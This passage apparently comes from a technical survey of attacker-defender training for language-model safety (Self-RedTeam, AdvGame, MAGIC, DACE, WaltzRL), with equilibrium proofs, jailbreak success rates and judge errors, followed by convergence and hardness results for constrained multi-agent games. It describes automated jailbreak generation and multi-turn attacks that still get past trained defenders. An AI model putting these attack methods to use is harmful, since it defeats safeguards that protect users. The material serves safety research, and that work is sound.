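| Safety rewards | Zero-sum | Not zero-sum | Zero-sum |
| Judge | Labels each reply | Picks the better of two | Labels each reply |
| Updates | Both roles together | Both models at every step | In turns, 15 steps each |
| Equilibrium | Nash | Nash, with an argument that it is unique | Subgame perfect |

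Self-RedTeam uses a policy gradient method that penalises moving away from the original model. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise rewards separately for each role, so that one model could learn from opposite goals.

AdvGame learns from comparisons. Let x be the prompt, y₁ the reply that the judge prefers, y₂ the other reply, and π_ref the reference model, which is a frozen copy from before training. The defender minimises

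−log σ( β log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the other one. The attacker minimises the same kind of loss over pairs of prompts. Moving averages of the two models generate the texts, which smooths out sudden changes.

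In MAGIC, the defender writes four replies to each prompt, and the update compares each reply's score with the average of the four. If all four scores are equal, the update is zero, so the defender learns nothing from an attack that never works. The attacker first trains on worked examples because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. Like MAGIC, *CHASE* (2026) alternates between updating the attacker and the defender.

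### Self-RedTeam's theorem

Suppose the judge gives −1 to a harmful reply, at least 0 to a safe one, and exactly 0 to a plain refusal. Liu and colleagues' theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives a harmful reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is at most −1.
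3. A defender that refused everything would score 0 against any attacker. The defender would therefore gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

The argument covers even prompts the attacker never sends, because the attacker could send them. It also works if refusals score more than 0, and with MAGIC's weights they always score at least 0.5. But if the weight on refusal decisions were 2 instead of 0.5, refusing a harmless request would score −1, and the third step would fail.

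The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. Language models usually sample their replies, and in that case the proof shows only that the expected score for each prompt is at least 0. For example, if 30% of the replies to a prompt are harmful and score −1, and the other 70% are safe and score 0.5, the expected score is 0.05, which satisfies the bound.

Such a defender can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose this is prompt A, and the only other prompt is B, a harmful request for which a refusal is the best reply and scores 0. The attacker always sends B, and the defender always refuses it. If the attacker sent A instead, the defender's score would rise to 0.05, so the attacker has no reason to switch. The defender has no reason to improve its replies to A, because it never receives that prompt. A real user might well send A, and would get a harmful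 reply 30% of the time.

### What subgame perfection repairs

A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In the example, the defender would have to answer A with only the safe reply. Wen and colleagues prove this in general. The best available score at any prompt is at least that of a refusal, and therefore at least 0. A policy that randomizes achieves the best expected score only if every reply it might give has that best score, so all of these replies are safe.

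This closes the gap, almost entirely because of the stronger definition. The defender's condition doesn't refer to the attacker, so a defender that meets it is safe whether or not anyone attacks. The attacker is useful during training because it finds prompts that the defender still answers badly.

A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so it can't meet the condition exactly. Training can make harmful replies rarer but not impossible.

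### AdvGame's unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They treat each policy as a table with a separate row of reply probabilities for every prompt. For a prompt x, the defender maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where R is the reward implied by the judge's preferences and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy is from the reference model. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, and the penalty curves strictly upward, so the difference has a single maximum:

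π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

If this solution doesn't depend on the attacker, we can fix the defender at π*. The attacker's problem then has the same form and also has a single solution.

However, the defender sees only the prompt, while its reward depends on the seed. Suppose a chemistry question could come from a student or a poisoner. Answering may be best on average if the attacker produces the question from harmless seeds 80% of the time, but refusing may be best if it uses harmful seeds that often. The defender's solution then depends on the attacker's policy and is no longer guaranteed to be unique. AdvGame makes such ambiguous prompts rarer by rejecting rewritten prompts that change the seed's meaning, but the attacker's goal is still to make one kind of request look like the other.

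The table also differs greatly from a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 pieces. A neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so changing its reply to one prompt changes its replies to others, and the training problem no longer has a single peak.

### One model or two, zero-sum or not

Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also worry that opposite goals interfere in shared weights, and that the attacker may learn to refuse its task. Wen and colleagues also expect conflicting gradients.

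The main argument for sharing weights between attacker and defender is that training takes less compute. A Self-RedTeam run takes about two to four hours on four graphics processors, whereas AdvGame's runs were allowed 48 hours on 16. Self-RedTeam's defenders were still clearly safer than the models they started from, so sharing weights doesn't prevent improvement.

The objection to zero-sum rewards is that an attacker could win too easily by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender answers a harmful seed helpfully or refuses a harmless one.

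How strong this objection is depends on the judge. A weakness of MAGIC's scores is that they don't penalize the defender for gibberish. Gibberish in reply to a harmless seed would probably count as a harmless answer, so the defender would get the full 1.5 points and the attacker would gain nothing.

Zero-sum rewards also have a theoretical advantage. Self-RedTeam's proof relies on an attacker that gains whenever the defender loses, since only such an attacker has a reason to look for the prompt on which the defender does worst. Wen and colleagues' proof doesn't need such an attacker because it directly requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt.

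No experiment isolates the effect of using separate models or of abandoning the zero-sum game. Paulus and colleagues tested a version of AdvGame that kept the two models and non-zero-sum rewards but used ordinary numerical scores. Its defender gave harmful replies to 22.3% of the attacks in the WildJailbreak test set, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for the full AdvGame. On the HarmBench test set, the rates were 14.9%, 16.8% and 4.7%. Much of AdvGame's advantage therefore comes from how it learns. MAGIC also does well with two models and zero-sum safety scores, which suggests that separate models help more than abandoning the zero-sum game.

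### Attack success, refusals and lost ability

Two later methods also train separate attackers and defenders. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGRPO. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that builds on MAGIC.

The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, before and after training. The first three columns give the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that produce a harmful reply. The next column gives the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answers. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a stronger model.

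| Method | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 → 48.9 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 → 8.5 | 31.6 → 4.7 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 100 → 94.4 | 29.9 → 27.6 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 → 19.8 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 33.7 → 33.2 |
| AdvGRPO | 85.9 → 31.7 | 18.8 → 8.1 | 39.3 → 25.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 | – |
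| DACE | 70.1 → 6.8 | 36.3 → 2.4 | 32.7 → 0.6 | 99.2 → 99.4 | 33.7 → 36.0 |

Only the MAGIC and DACE results are directly comparable, because they share a test procedure. Across the other papers, even the untrained model's rate on WildJailbreak ranges from 69.6% to 86.4%, depending on the judge and the set-up.

Other models lost more. AdvGame's version of Llama-3.1-8B answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%. MAGIC lowered the AlpacaEval score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.1% to 31.0%. Self-RedTeam lowered the same model's score from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary training on helpful answers raised the score to 38.1%, but it also raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%.

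The trained defenders remain vulnerable to stronger attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that none of the models had trained against, succeeded on 75% of HarmBench requests against the untrained 7B model, 54.7% against MAGIC's defender and 42.8% against DACE's. When an attacker could spread a request over several turns and try ten strategies, it succeeded on 85.4% of requests against MAGIC and 79.1% against DACE.

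Training the attacker helps, but not always by lowering attack success. With a fixed attacker that had learned only the output format, AdvGame's attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Removing the moving averages raised it more, to 49.5%. In MAGIC, training the attacker made the defender less prone to refuse, but not safer as measured by attack success. Freezing the attacker lowered the rate from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the defender then answered only 81.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, instead of 94.5%.

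### Has training reached an equilibrium?

The theorems describe an equilibrium of the game as the judge scores it. They don't show that training reaches that equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues explicitly make no such claim. Reaching an equilibrium through training is hard even in much smaller games.

Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another. It gradually became harder for the attacker to improve, and they concluded that the game had reached an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues later tested the same method, MAGIC, with 600 harmful requests. After 300 steps, MAGIC's attacker succeeded against MAGIC's defender on 3.8% of requests, while an untrained model in the attacker's role succeeded on 10.5%. The trained attacker was therefore not playing a best response. It was also weaker against four other models, with an average success rate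 of 14.3%, compared with 33.5% for the untrained attacker. Wen and colleagues stopped training at step 200, but at step 150 the attacker was already worse than the untrained one against MAGIC's defender, with a success rate of 7.7%.

The low success rate at the end of training thus partly reflected a failing attacker. An attacker that has found one good trick tends to repeat it, and once the defender has learned to resist the trick, neither side learns much. The defender may also forget how to handle earlier attacks.

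DACE addresses both problems. It sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and gives the attacker a bonus for using neglected cells. It also stores successful attacks and keeps testing the defender on them. If an attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated success rate is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). Both counts shrink by 10% each round, so old results lose influence. DACE picks attacks at random, favouring those with high or uncertain success rates. As in fictitious play, the defender trains against its opponent's past attacks as well as its current ones.

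DACE's attacker kept improving against other models, reaching a 67.7% success rate. Late in training, its attacks covered 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. But against DACE's own defender it succeeded on only 5.3% of requests, while the untrained attacker succeeded on 10.3%. Yu and colleagues take the low rate as evidence of a strong defender. The defender may be strong, but the untrained attacker's higher rate means that DACE's attacker isn't playing a best response either.

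Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same loss of variety. Two techniques for keeping the attacker's word choice random didn't solve the problem, because an attacker can vary its words and keep the same strategy. The team also found that a defender facing an untrained attacker wins too easily to learn much, so they train the attacker first. Paulus and colleagues had found AdvGRPO's type of update unstable, but it was stable in all three runs of each variant that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. Stable training evidently isn't enough to keep the attacker varied.

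### Cooperation instead of attack

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WaltzRL, which uses a conversation agent and a feedback agent but no trained attacker. The conversation agent answers prompts from a fixed dataset. The feedback agent decides whether each answer is unsafe or an unnecessary refusal and, if so, advises the conversation agent on how to revise it. Developers deploy both agents together. The feedback agent resembles DESTA's safety agent, except that it advises instead of taking over.

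The conversation agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer is both safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the change in that score after the revision, so it earns 1 for repairing an answer and −1 for making a good one bad. This reward counts only if the feedback agent's assessment of the original answer matches the judge's. Both agents therefore benefit from better answers.

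The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for both agents. The table shows percentages. Unnecessary refusals were measured on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

| Method | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0 | 45.3 |
| One model trained alone | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| The same, with a safety filter | 7.3 | 20.7 |
| WaltzRL, conversation agent frozen | 8.1 | 22.4 |
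| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 9.9 |

Advice can correct both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, while a filter can only block answers and so makes unnecessary refusals more common. The content of the advice also matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave the original model a standard sentence based on the judge's correct verdict, it still refused 28.2% of the harmless prompts. General ability hardly changed, with the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, going from 68.0% to 68.1%. The feedback agent intervened on only 6.7% of ordinary requests.

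These are good results, but WaltzRL has no equilibrium theorem, and its fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the agents' weaknesses. A sensible next step would be to train an attacker against the two agents together.

### When the judge is wrong

In all these games, rewards depend on the judge's verdict, not on actual harm. If the judge misses some kind of harmful reply, the defender isn't penalized for giving it, and the attacker isn't rewarded for eliciting it or finding more like it. The game therefore can't correct the judge, and a defender that meets the theorems' conditions may still cause harm wherever the judge is wrong.

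Training can also magnify small errors. Suppose a reference model gives a harmful reply to some prompt 30% of the time and a safe one otherwise. With β = 0.1, as in AdvGame, the harmful share at the formula's optimum falls to 0.7% if the judge prefers the safe reply in 60% of comparisons, but rises to 96% if the judge prefers the harmful reply in 60%.

MAGIC's defender looks far safer when scored by Qwen3Guard, the judge used in training, than when scored by GPT-4o. On plain HarmBench requests, the untrained 7B model had similar attack success rates under both judges, 25.0% with Qwen3Guard and 25.6% with GPT-4o. After training, the rates were 1.9% and 13.4%. Some of this new gap may come from differences between the two test set-ups. The defender probably didn't just learn Qwen3Guard's particular mistakes, since Self-RedTeam's defender, trained with a different judge, shows a similar gap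 of 4.7% against 19.4%.

Self-RedTeam's gains are unlikely to come from the quirks of one judge. Liu and colleagues found that defenders trained with Qwen3Guard also improved according to WildGuard, and that attack success fell in tests that used other judges. These results don't rule out errors that the judges share.

Comparing two replies seems more reliable than scoring each individually. When Paulus and colleagues switched AdvGame to individual scores, training rewards looked better, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. Comparisons have weaknesses too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that an opening apology could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. It also warns that judges become less reliable when they face jailbreak attacks or replies from unfamiliar models. Attacker-defender training creates these conditions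 because both the prompts and the replies keep changing.

Judges can also make a defender look worse than it is. Many tests count an attack as successful if any of ten attempts works. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on about 18% of requests.

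## Which convergence guarantees hold in general environments

No theorem shows that training an attacker against a defender reaches an equilibrium, and the same is true of most environments with many states, several agents and incomplete information. Researchers have proved convergence for a few classes of games. Other proofs indicate that, outside those classes, no fast algorithm is likely to reach some of the most natural targets. Most of these results concern games without safety limits, so a designer who adds a limit also has to check whether the proof still holds.

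### Games that learning can solve

Two-player zero-sum Markov games are the best understood. Shapley's method gives every state a table of payoffs, each combining the immediate reward with the current estimate for the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ < 1. It then replaces the state's estimate with the equilibrium value of its table. A zero-sum table's value never changes by more than its most-changed entry, and the discount shrinks changes in the estimates, so the update is a contraction and the estimates converge from any starting point. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, also cite a fast learning method whose distance from Nash equilibrium is proportional to 1/T after T rounds.

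Potential games are also tractable, because agents that take turns improving their own returns can't cycle back to an earlier combination of policies. Constrained potential games can include a cap shared by all agents.

In other games, fast algorithms can find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if policies may depend on time. As in a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal gives each agent a recommended action, but the agent must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing the recommendation. Suppose a run lasts H steps. Nothing follows the last step, so each state there is a one-step game, and linear programming can find its CCE. The resulting payoffs determine the future values for step H − 1, and the algorithm repeats the calculation for each earlier step until it reaches the first.

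Agents can also learn such an equilibrium. Yorulmaz and Basar prove that the most any agent could gain by ignoring the signal falls as (log T)/T over T rounds, whereas the best earlier bound was (log T)⁵/T. Leaving out constants, after a million rounds the new bound is about 0.000014 and the earlier one about 0.5. The new bound grows with the number of actions A as (log A)², while the best bound for a full correlated equilibrium grows as A^2.5. With 100 actions, these factors are about 21 and 100,000.

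The theorem assumes that each agent can obtain its exact expected reward and next-state probabilities, given the others' current policies. The equilibrium is also a mixture of the agents' earlier policies, which they choose among using shared random numbers, so it has the same weakness as averaged Lagrange multiplier methods.

The model has no cap on cumulative cost. Adding one would prevent backward induction unless the state recorded the cost so far, because the cost allowed at the last step would depend on what the agents had already incurred.

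### Policies without a clock

Engineers usually train stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. A policy that also depends on time is larger because it needs a separate rule for each time step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that means about 690 rules before the remaining rewards carry less than 0.1% of the total weight. Such a policy also needs a definite starting time, which a car in continuous traffic doesn't have.

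With stationary policies, the calculation becomes circular if states can recur, because the best action in a state depends on future values, which in turn depend on how the agents act in that state. A contraction argument like Shapley's resolves this for a single agent or a zero-sum game. In general-sum games, however, a tiny change in payoffs can switch the equilibrium and make an agent's value jump. The proof for constrained Stackelberg Q-learning needed a special condition to exclude such jumps.

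The complexity class PPAD contains problems of this kind, where a solution exists but may be hard to find. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, describes its standard problem. Arrows join 2^m points, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. Two small programs return the next and the previous point. One given point has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. The line must end somewhere, and the task is to find that end or an end of any other line. With m = 100, following the arrows could take 10³⁰ steps.

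A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows that no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium within error ε, in time polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. This holds even for one-step games with two players, so it also holds for Markov games, which include them.

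A shared signal makes equilibria easy to find in one-step games, but not in Markov games with stationary policies. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-hard even with two players, a discount factor of γ = 1/2 and a fixed permitted error. The proof uses games in which only one player acts in each state, so the signal has no simultaneous actions to coordinate, and finding a CCE is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

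*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing these equilibria is PPAD-hard even when players don't take turns. The result holds for any fixed γ of at least 1/16, in games with two players, each with two actions, where both affect the rewards but only one affects the next state. The proof builds games from small parts that act like logic gates, so any equilibrium gives the solution to a hard circuit problem. If the equilibrium condition only has to hold on average over starting states, hardness at a fixed error depends on an unproved conjecture from *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015).

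Small changes make the problem easy again. If one player affects only the next state and the others affect only the rewards, an algorithm can solve the reward game in each state and then solve an ordinary Markov decision process for the player who affects the next state. When one player controls the transitions, learning is also efficient if the agents draw one shared random number at the start of a run and use it to pick stationary policies for the whole run.

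Farina and colleagues also explain why a proof by contraction is unlikely to exist. A contraction with reasonable constants would imply that PPAD is contained in PLS, a class of local search problems, and that would be a surprising result in complexity theory.

Adding a safety cap can't make these problems easier in general, because any game without a cap can be written as a game with a cap so high that no policy exceeds it.

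### When one player's limit depends on the other's choice

Constraints that couple the players' choices can make an easy problem hard. Suppose a leader picks x between −1 and 1 to minimise x² − y², and a follower picks y to maximise it. Without a coupled constraint, both choose 0. If y must equal 2x, the leader's choice determines the follower's, so the leader minimises x² − 4x² = −3x², which is lowest at both x = −1 and x = 1.

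The leader only has to compare two endpoints when there is one variable, but there may be 2¹⁰⁰ corners when 100 variables interact. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (2021) proves that such leader-follower problems are NP-hard, even when the objective is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. The same problem is not NP-hard without the coupled constraints.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues prove a related result for players who choose simultaneously in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024). If the two players have different constraints that depend on both choices, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the objective is linear in each player's choice. This matters for safety because separate caps on two cars' collision costs have this form, since what one car may do depends on how the other drives.

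### What hardness leaves open

Hardness results describe the worst case over all games. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* points out that its results don't necessarily make games hard to solve in practice. A particular driving task may have structure that the hard examples lack.

Slow convergence is also possible. D'Andrea and Light cite a 2016 method by Hakami and Dehghan that converges to the set of stationary correlated equilibria in general-sum games with constraints. However, no learning rule can reach such an equilibrium in polynomial time in every game unless all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. This is because a computer could simulate the learners, which would turn the rule into a polynomial-time algorithm for finding these equilibria.

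Checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. In a finite game with known rules, an engineer can check a candidate equilibrium by solving a linear programme for each agent's best response to the others' policies, even with a cost constraint.

Some more precise bounds on running time have lost their support because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a certain kind of logical formula with n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The PPAD-hardness results above don't use ETH, so the refutation doesn't affect them.

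Two related results did rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, used it to show that their algorithm for planning with imperfect sensors was nearly as fast as possible. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) mentions an ETH-based bound for finding the approximate Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Both conclusions may still be true. A slightly weaker assumption, such as that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^0.9) steps, is compatible with the new algorithm and might support similar bounds.

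For any fixed permitted error, a known algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-step, two-player game with n actions in n^(O(log n)) steps. Rubinstein proves that this is nearly optimal under a separate assumption, ETH for PPAD, which is that the line problem takes 2^(Ω̃(L)) steps, where L is the length of the problem's description.

The new algorithm also solves the line problem faster, because a 3-SAT formula of proportional size can describe the search for an end. But Ω̃ ignores factors that are powers of log L, and the algorithm reduces the exponent by less than such a factor. It therefore refutes a stricter version of Rubinstein's assumption that requires 2^(cL) steps, but not the assumption as stated.

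### What a complex environment breaks

A typical convergence proof shows that training visits every state often enough and that the critic's estimates approach the true values of the current policies. It then shows that policy updates make progress and can stop only at an equilibrium. Each feature of a realistic environment interferes with at least one of these steps.

Continuous states undermine the first step, since training can't visit infinitely many states. Dividing the space into cells helps only if the bounds don't get worse as the cells shrink. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) has a constant of 2/(ρ_min(1 − γ)) in its proof, where ρ_min is the lowest probability that a run starts in any given state and γ is the discount factor. With a million cells and γ = 0.99, this constant is at least 200 million, and it grows as the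 grid gets finer.

An agent whose policy is stored as a table can adjust its behaviour in each state separately. For a broad class of games with such policies, *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) proves that any point where no agent can gain by a small change to its own policy is a Nash equilibrium, provided runs can start in every state. This result does not hold for neural networks, because their weights are shared across states, so training can stop far from a best response.

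If the agent doesn't observe the full state, the value of an action depends on the whole history. Planning is then PSPACE-hard in general, even for one agent that knows the rules. Forgetting the history doesn't avoid this difficulty, as Garrido-Merchán notes that even deciding whether a player can secure a given payoff is NP-hard if players forget what they have seen.

Golowich and colleagues found an exception. If sensors are informative enough, the agent's estimate of the hidden state soon stops depending on its initial guess, so it needs only a short memory. Suppose there are 100 states, and a sensor reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. Their bound then gives an error of at most 0.01 after 143 steps. But with 100 possible observations and five actions, there are about 10³⁸⁶ histories of that length, so the algorithm is far from practical.

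*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) extends this approach to several agents that share information, for example with a delay of one step. Its algorithms find approximate Nash equilibria in zero-sum and cooperative games, and approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibria in other games. The assumption that agents share information could hold for cars from one manufacturer, but probably not for rival drivers.

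When agents keep learning, the values the critic estimates keep changing, and it is hard to define what an agent should have done. Calculating the return another policy would have received over all of training requires knowing how the other agents would have learned in response.

With coupled safety limits, best responses can change abruptly as agents enter or leave the safe region. Kalogiannis and colleagues keep the players' policy sets independent because this gives a stronger guarantee that best responses change gradually. Coupling across states also prevents a solver from treating each state as a separate small game.

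### The equilibrium that standard algorithms reach

D'Andrea and Light define the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium (MBCCE) as a target that matches what ordinary learning rules achieve. A lottery picks a stationary policy for each agent. The agents see the current state but not the lottery's result. Each agent can follow the policy picked for it or take a fixed action now, after which everyone follows the picked policies. The lottery is an MBCCE if, in every state that occurs, no agent would do better on average by taking a fixed action.

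To approach this set, the agents need accurate critics and low regret in each state. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned, according to its critic, by always taking the best single action in that state. D'Andrea and Light prove that the agents' total distance from the equilibrium condition differs from their average regret by at most 2N times the critics' average error, where N is the number of agents. With two agents and an average error of 0.01, the difference is at most 0.04.

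Two algorithms have proven convergence rates. An actor-critic method learns from one continuous run, and after T steps its bound shrinks like T^(−r) for any r below 1/(2N(d + 1) + 4), where N is the number of agents and d is the number of steps that may be needed to get from one state to another. With two agents and d = 10, r must be below 1/48, so halving the bound takes almost 300 trillion times as many steps. A policy gradient method that learns in separate episodes needs only eight times as many episodes to halve its bound.

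The model has no safety constraints, and its distance measure can understate danger because it weights each state by how often it occurs. If the steps just before a crash make up 0.1% of all steps, an average loss of 10 in those steps adds only 0.01 to the total.

D'Andrea and Light also prove a converse, that for every MBCCE, some learning algorithms with vanishing regret and vanishing critic error converge to it. A designer who knows only that the agents' regret and critic error vanish must therefore plan for the worst MBCCE.

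That worst case may still be acceptable. In the merging game, MBCCE is the same as CCE, and the highest possible crash rate is 5/(K + 10), where K is each car's crash penalty. This rate is one in six with K = 20, as under the bad signal described earlier, and one in 1,000 with K = 4,990. A large penalty can therefore limit crashes in the long run even if the policies never converge.

### Risk-averse agents

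Another approach changes the agents instead of the game. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, studied players who are cautious and choose partly at random. In the notation of their 2026 paper, player i in a one-step game with payoff table Rᵢ chooses πᵢ to maximise

min over p of [ πᵢᵀRᵢp + D(p, π₋ᵢ)/τᵢ ] − εᵢν(πᵢ).

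Each player assumes that an adversary replaces the other player's policy π₋ᵢ with a policy p that is worse for the player. The term D penalises the adversary for moving p away from π₋ᵢ. A larger τᵢ weakens this penalty and makes the player more risk-averse. The function ν favours more random policies, and a larger εᵢ strengthens this effect.

For standard choices of D and ν, the game has exactly one equilibrium if

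16 · ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ > 1.

With ε = 0.2 for both players, τ must exceed 1.25. The condition doesn't depend on the payoffs. With suitable choices of D and ν, the equilibrium also changes gradually when the payoffs change, so the update over all states is a contraction if γ is below some threshold.

The 2025 method had to compute an equilibrium at every update. In 2026, Zhang and Mazumdar removed this requirement with an actor-critic method whose actor learns faster than its critic, the reverse of the usual order. When the rules of the game are known and the step sizes are constant, the error shrinks by a fixed factor per step. The version that learns from samples assumes that every pair of policies keeps returning to every state, which excludes environments where a wreck is permanent.

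In a simulated game of tag, the method earned an average reward of 36.7 over five runs, compared with 35.5 and 30.2 for two standard methods. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs, but the new method's results varied least. Some of the experiments did not meet the theorem's condition, so they support the claim that risk aversion stabilizes training more than the claim that the theorem applies.

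Risk aversion can improve safety. In the merging game, extremely risk-averse cars with almost no enforced randomness each go with probability 1/7. They crash in 2% of merges, compared with 8.2% in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and each still gets an average payoff of 1.43.

Enforced randomness makes agents sometimes choose costly actions. If one action always costs 20 more than another, an agent with ε = 0.2 and the logarithmic ν used in the convergence theory still chooses the costlier action about 1% of the time. The method has no cost cap, and if the game includes a catastrophic action, the agent will sometimes take it.

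### Putting the limit inside the objective

In a convex Markov game, an agent's objective can be any concave function of how often it takes each action in each state. Ordinary total reward is the linear case. The objective can also include a soft safety limit, such as the augmented Lagrangian's quadratic penalty, (β/2)(C(π) − d)², which applies when the cost C(π) exceeds the cap d. If the other agents' policies are fixed, C is linear in the agent's own state-action frequencies, so subtracting the penalty keeps the objective concave.

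With this flexibility, dynamic programming no longer applies. Whether one more violation matters depends on how many occur elsewhere, so a state no longer has a value of its own. Policy gradient methods still work in the tabular case. Although the problem is not concave in the policy, it is concave in the visit frequencies, so with a single agent it has no suboptimal local maxima.

Kalogiannis and colleagues prove global convergence to Nash equilibrium for two-player zero-sum games of this kind. They add a small term that gives one player a unique, gradually changing best response. The other player updates slowly enough for the first to keep up. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/ε.

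Barakat and colleagues cover potential games with any number of agents. Halving the error takes 4 times as many updates with exact gradients, 16 times as many samples with a simulator, or 32 times as many samples from ordinary runs.

A shared penalty of this kind can succeed where a Lagrange multiplier fails. In the one-step game with a duality gap, setting β = 100 creates an equilibrium where each agent chooses action 2 with probability 0.718. The agents then earn a reward of 3.11 and incur a cost of 0.516, slightly above the cap of 0.5. A larger β reduces the excess but makes the objective steeper, so training needs smaller steps. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium but not the best one, so the agents can still settle on action 1 and earn only 3.

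### Local guarantees, regret bounds and banned actions

Local convergence theorems, such as the one for MAGICS, allow more general objectives but require a starting point close to equilibrium. Adding a penalty for constraint violations can invalidate even this local guarantee, as in the example of choosing between Fast and Slow. Regret bounds don't require starting near equilibrium, but they limit only cumulative totals.

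Most of these results are compatible with one type of constraint, a list of banned actions for each state that is fixed before training. If every state keeps at least one permitted action, the bans produce a smaller game of the same kind. A risk-averse agent then randomizes only over permitted actions.

A worst-case safety value function, which treats the other agents as a disturbance, can determine which actions to ban. The agents then never leave the controlled invariant set, so they can no longer reach a wrecked state. This removes one conflict between safety and the convergence theorems that require agents to keep returning to every state, but the agents must still keep returning to every state that remains.

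The bans are only as reliable as the value function, and in the merging game they would again make both cars yield. An average cap or a limit on joint actions reduces to separate bans only if the bans are this cautious, so shared limits need their own convergence proofs.

The table lists the main guarantees. "Bans" means that the result still holds after a designer removes fixed actions from each state, provided the remaining game meets its assumptions.

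| Setting | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Safety limits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum game | Nash equilibrium, error proportional to 1/T | Finite game | Bans |
| Potential game with a shared cap | Approximate generalized Nash equilibrium | Finite game, safe start, slack below the cap | Average cap |
| General-sum game, time-dependent policies (Yorulmaz and Basar) | CCE, error proportional to (log T)/T | Fixed run length, exact expected payoffs, shared random numbers | Bans |
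| General-sum game, stationary policies (Farina and colleagues) | No polynomial-time algorithm for Nash equilibrium or CCE unless PPAD is easy | Worst case over all games | Caps don't remove the hardness |
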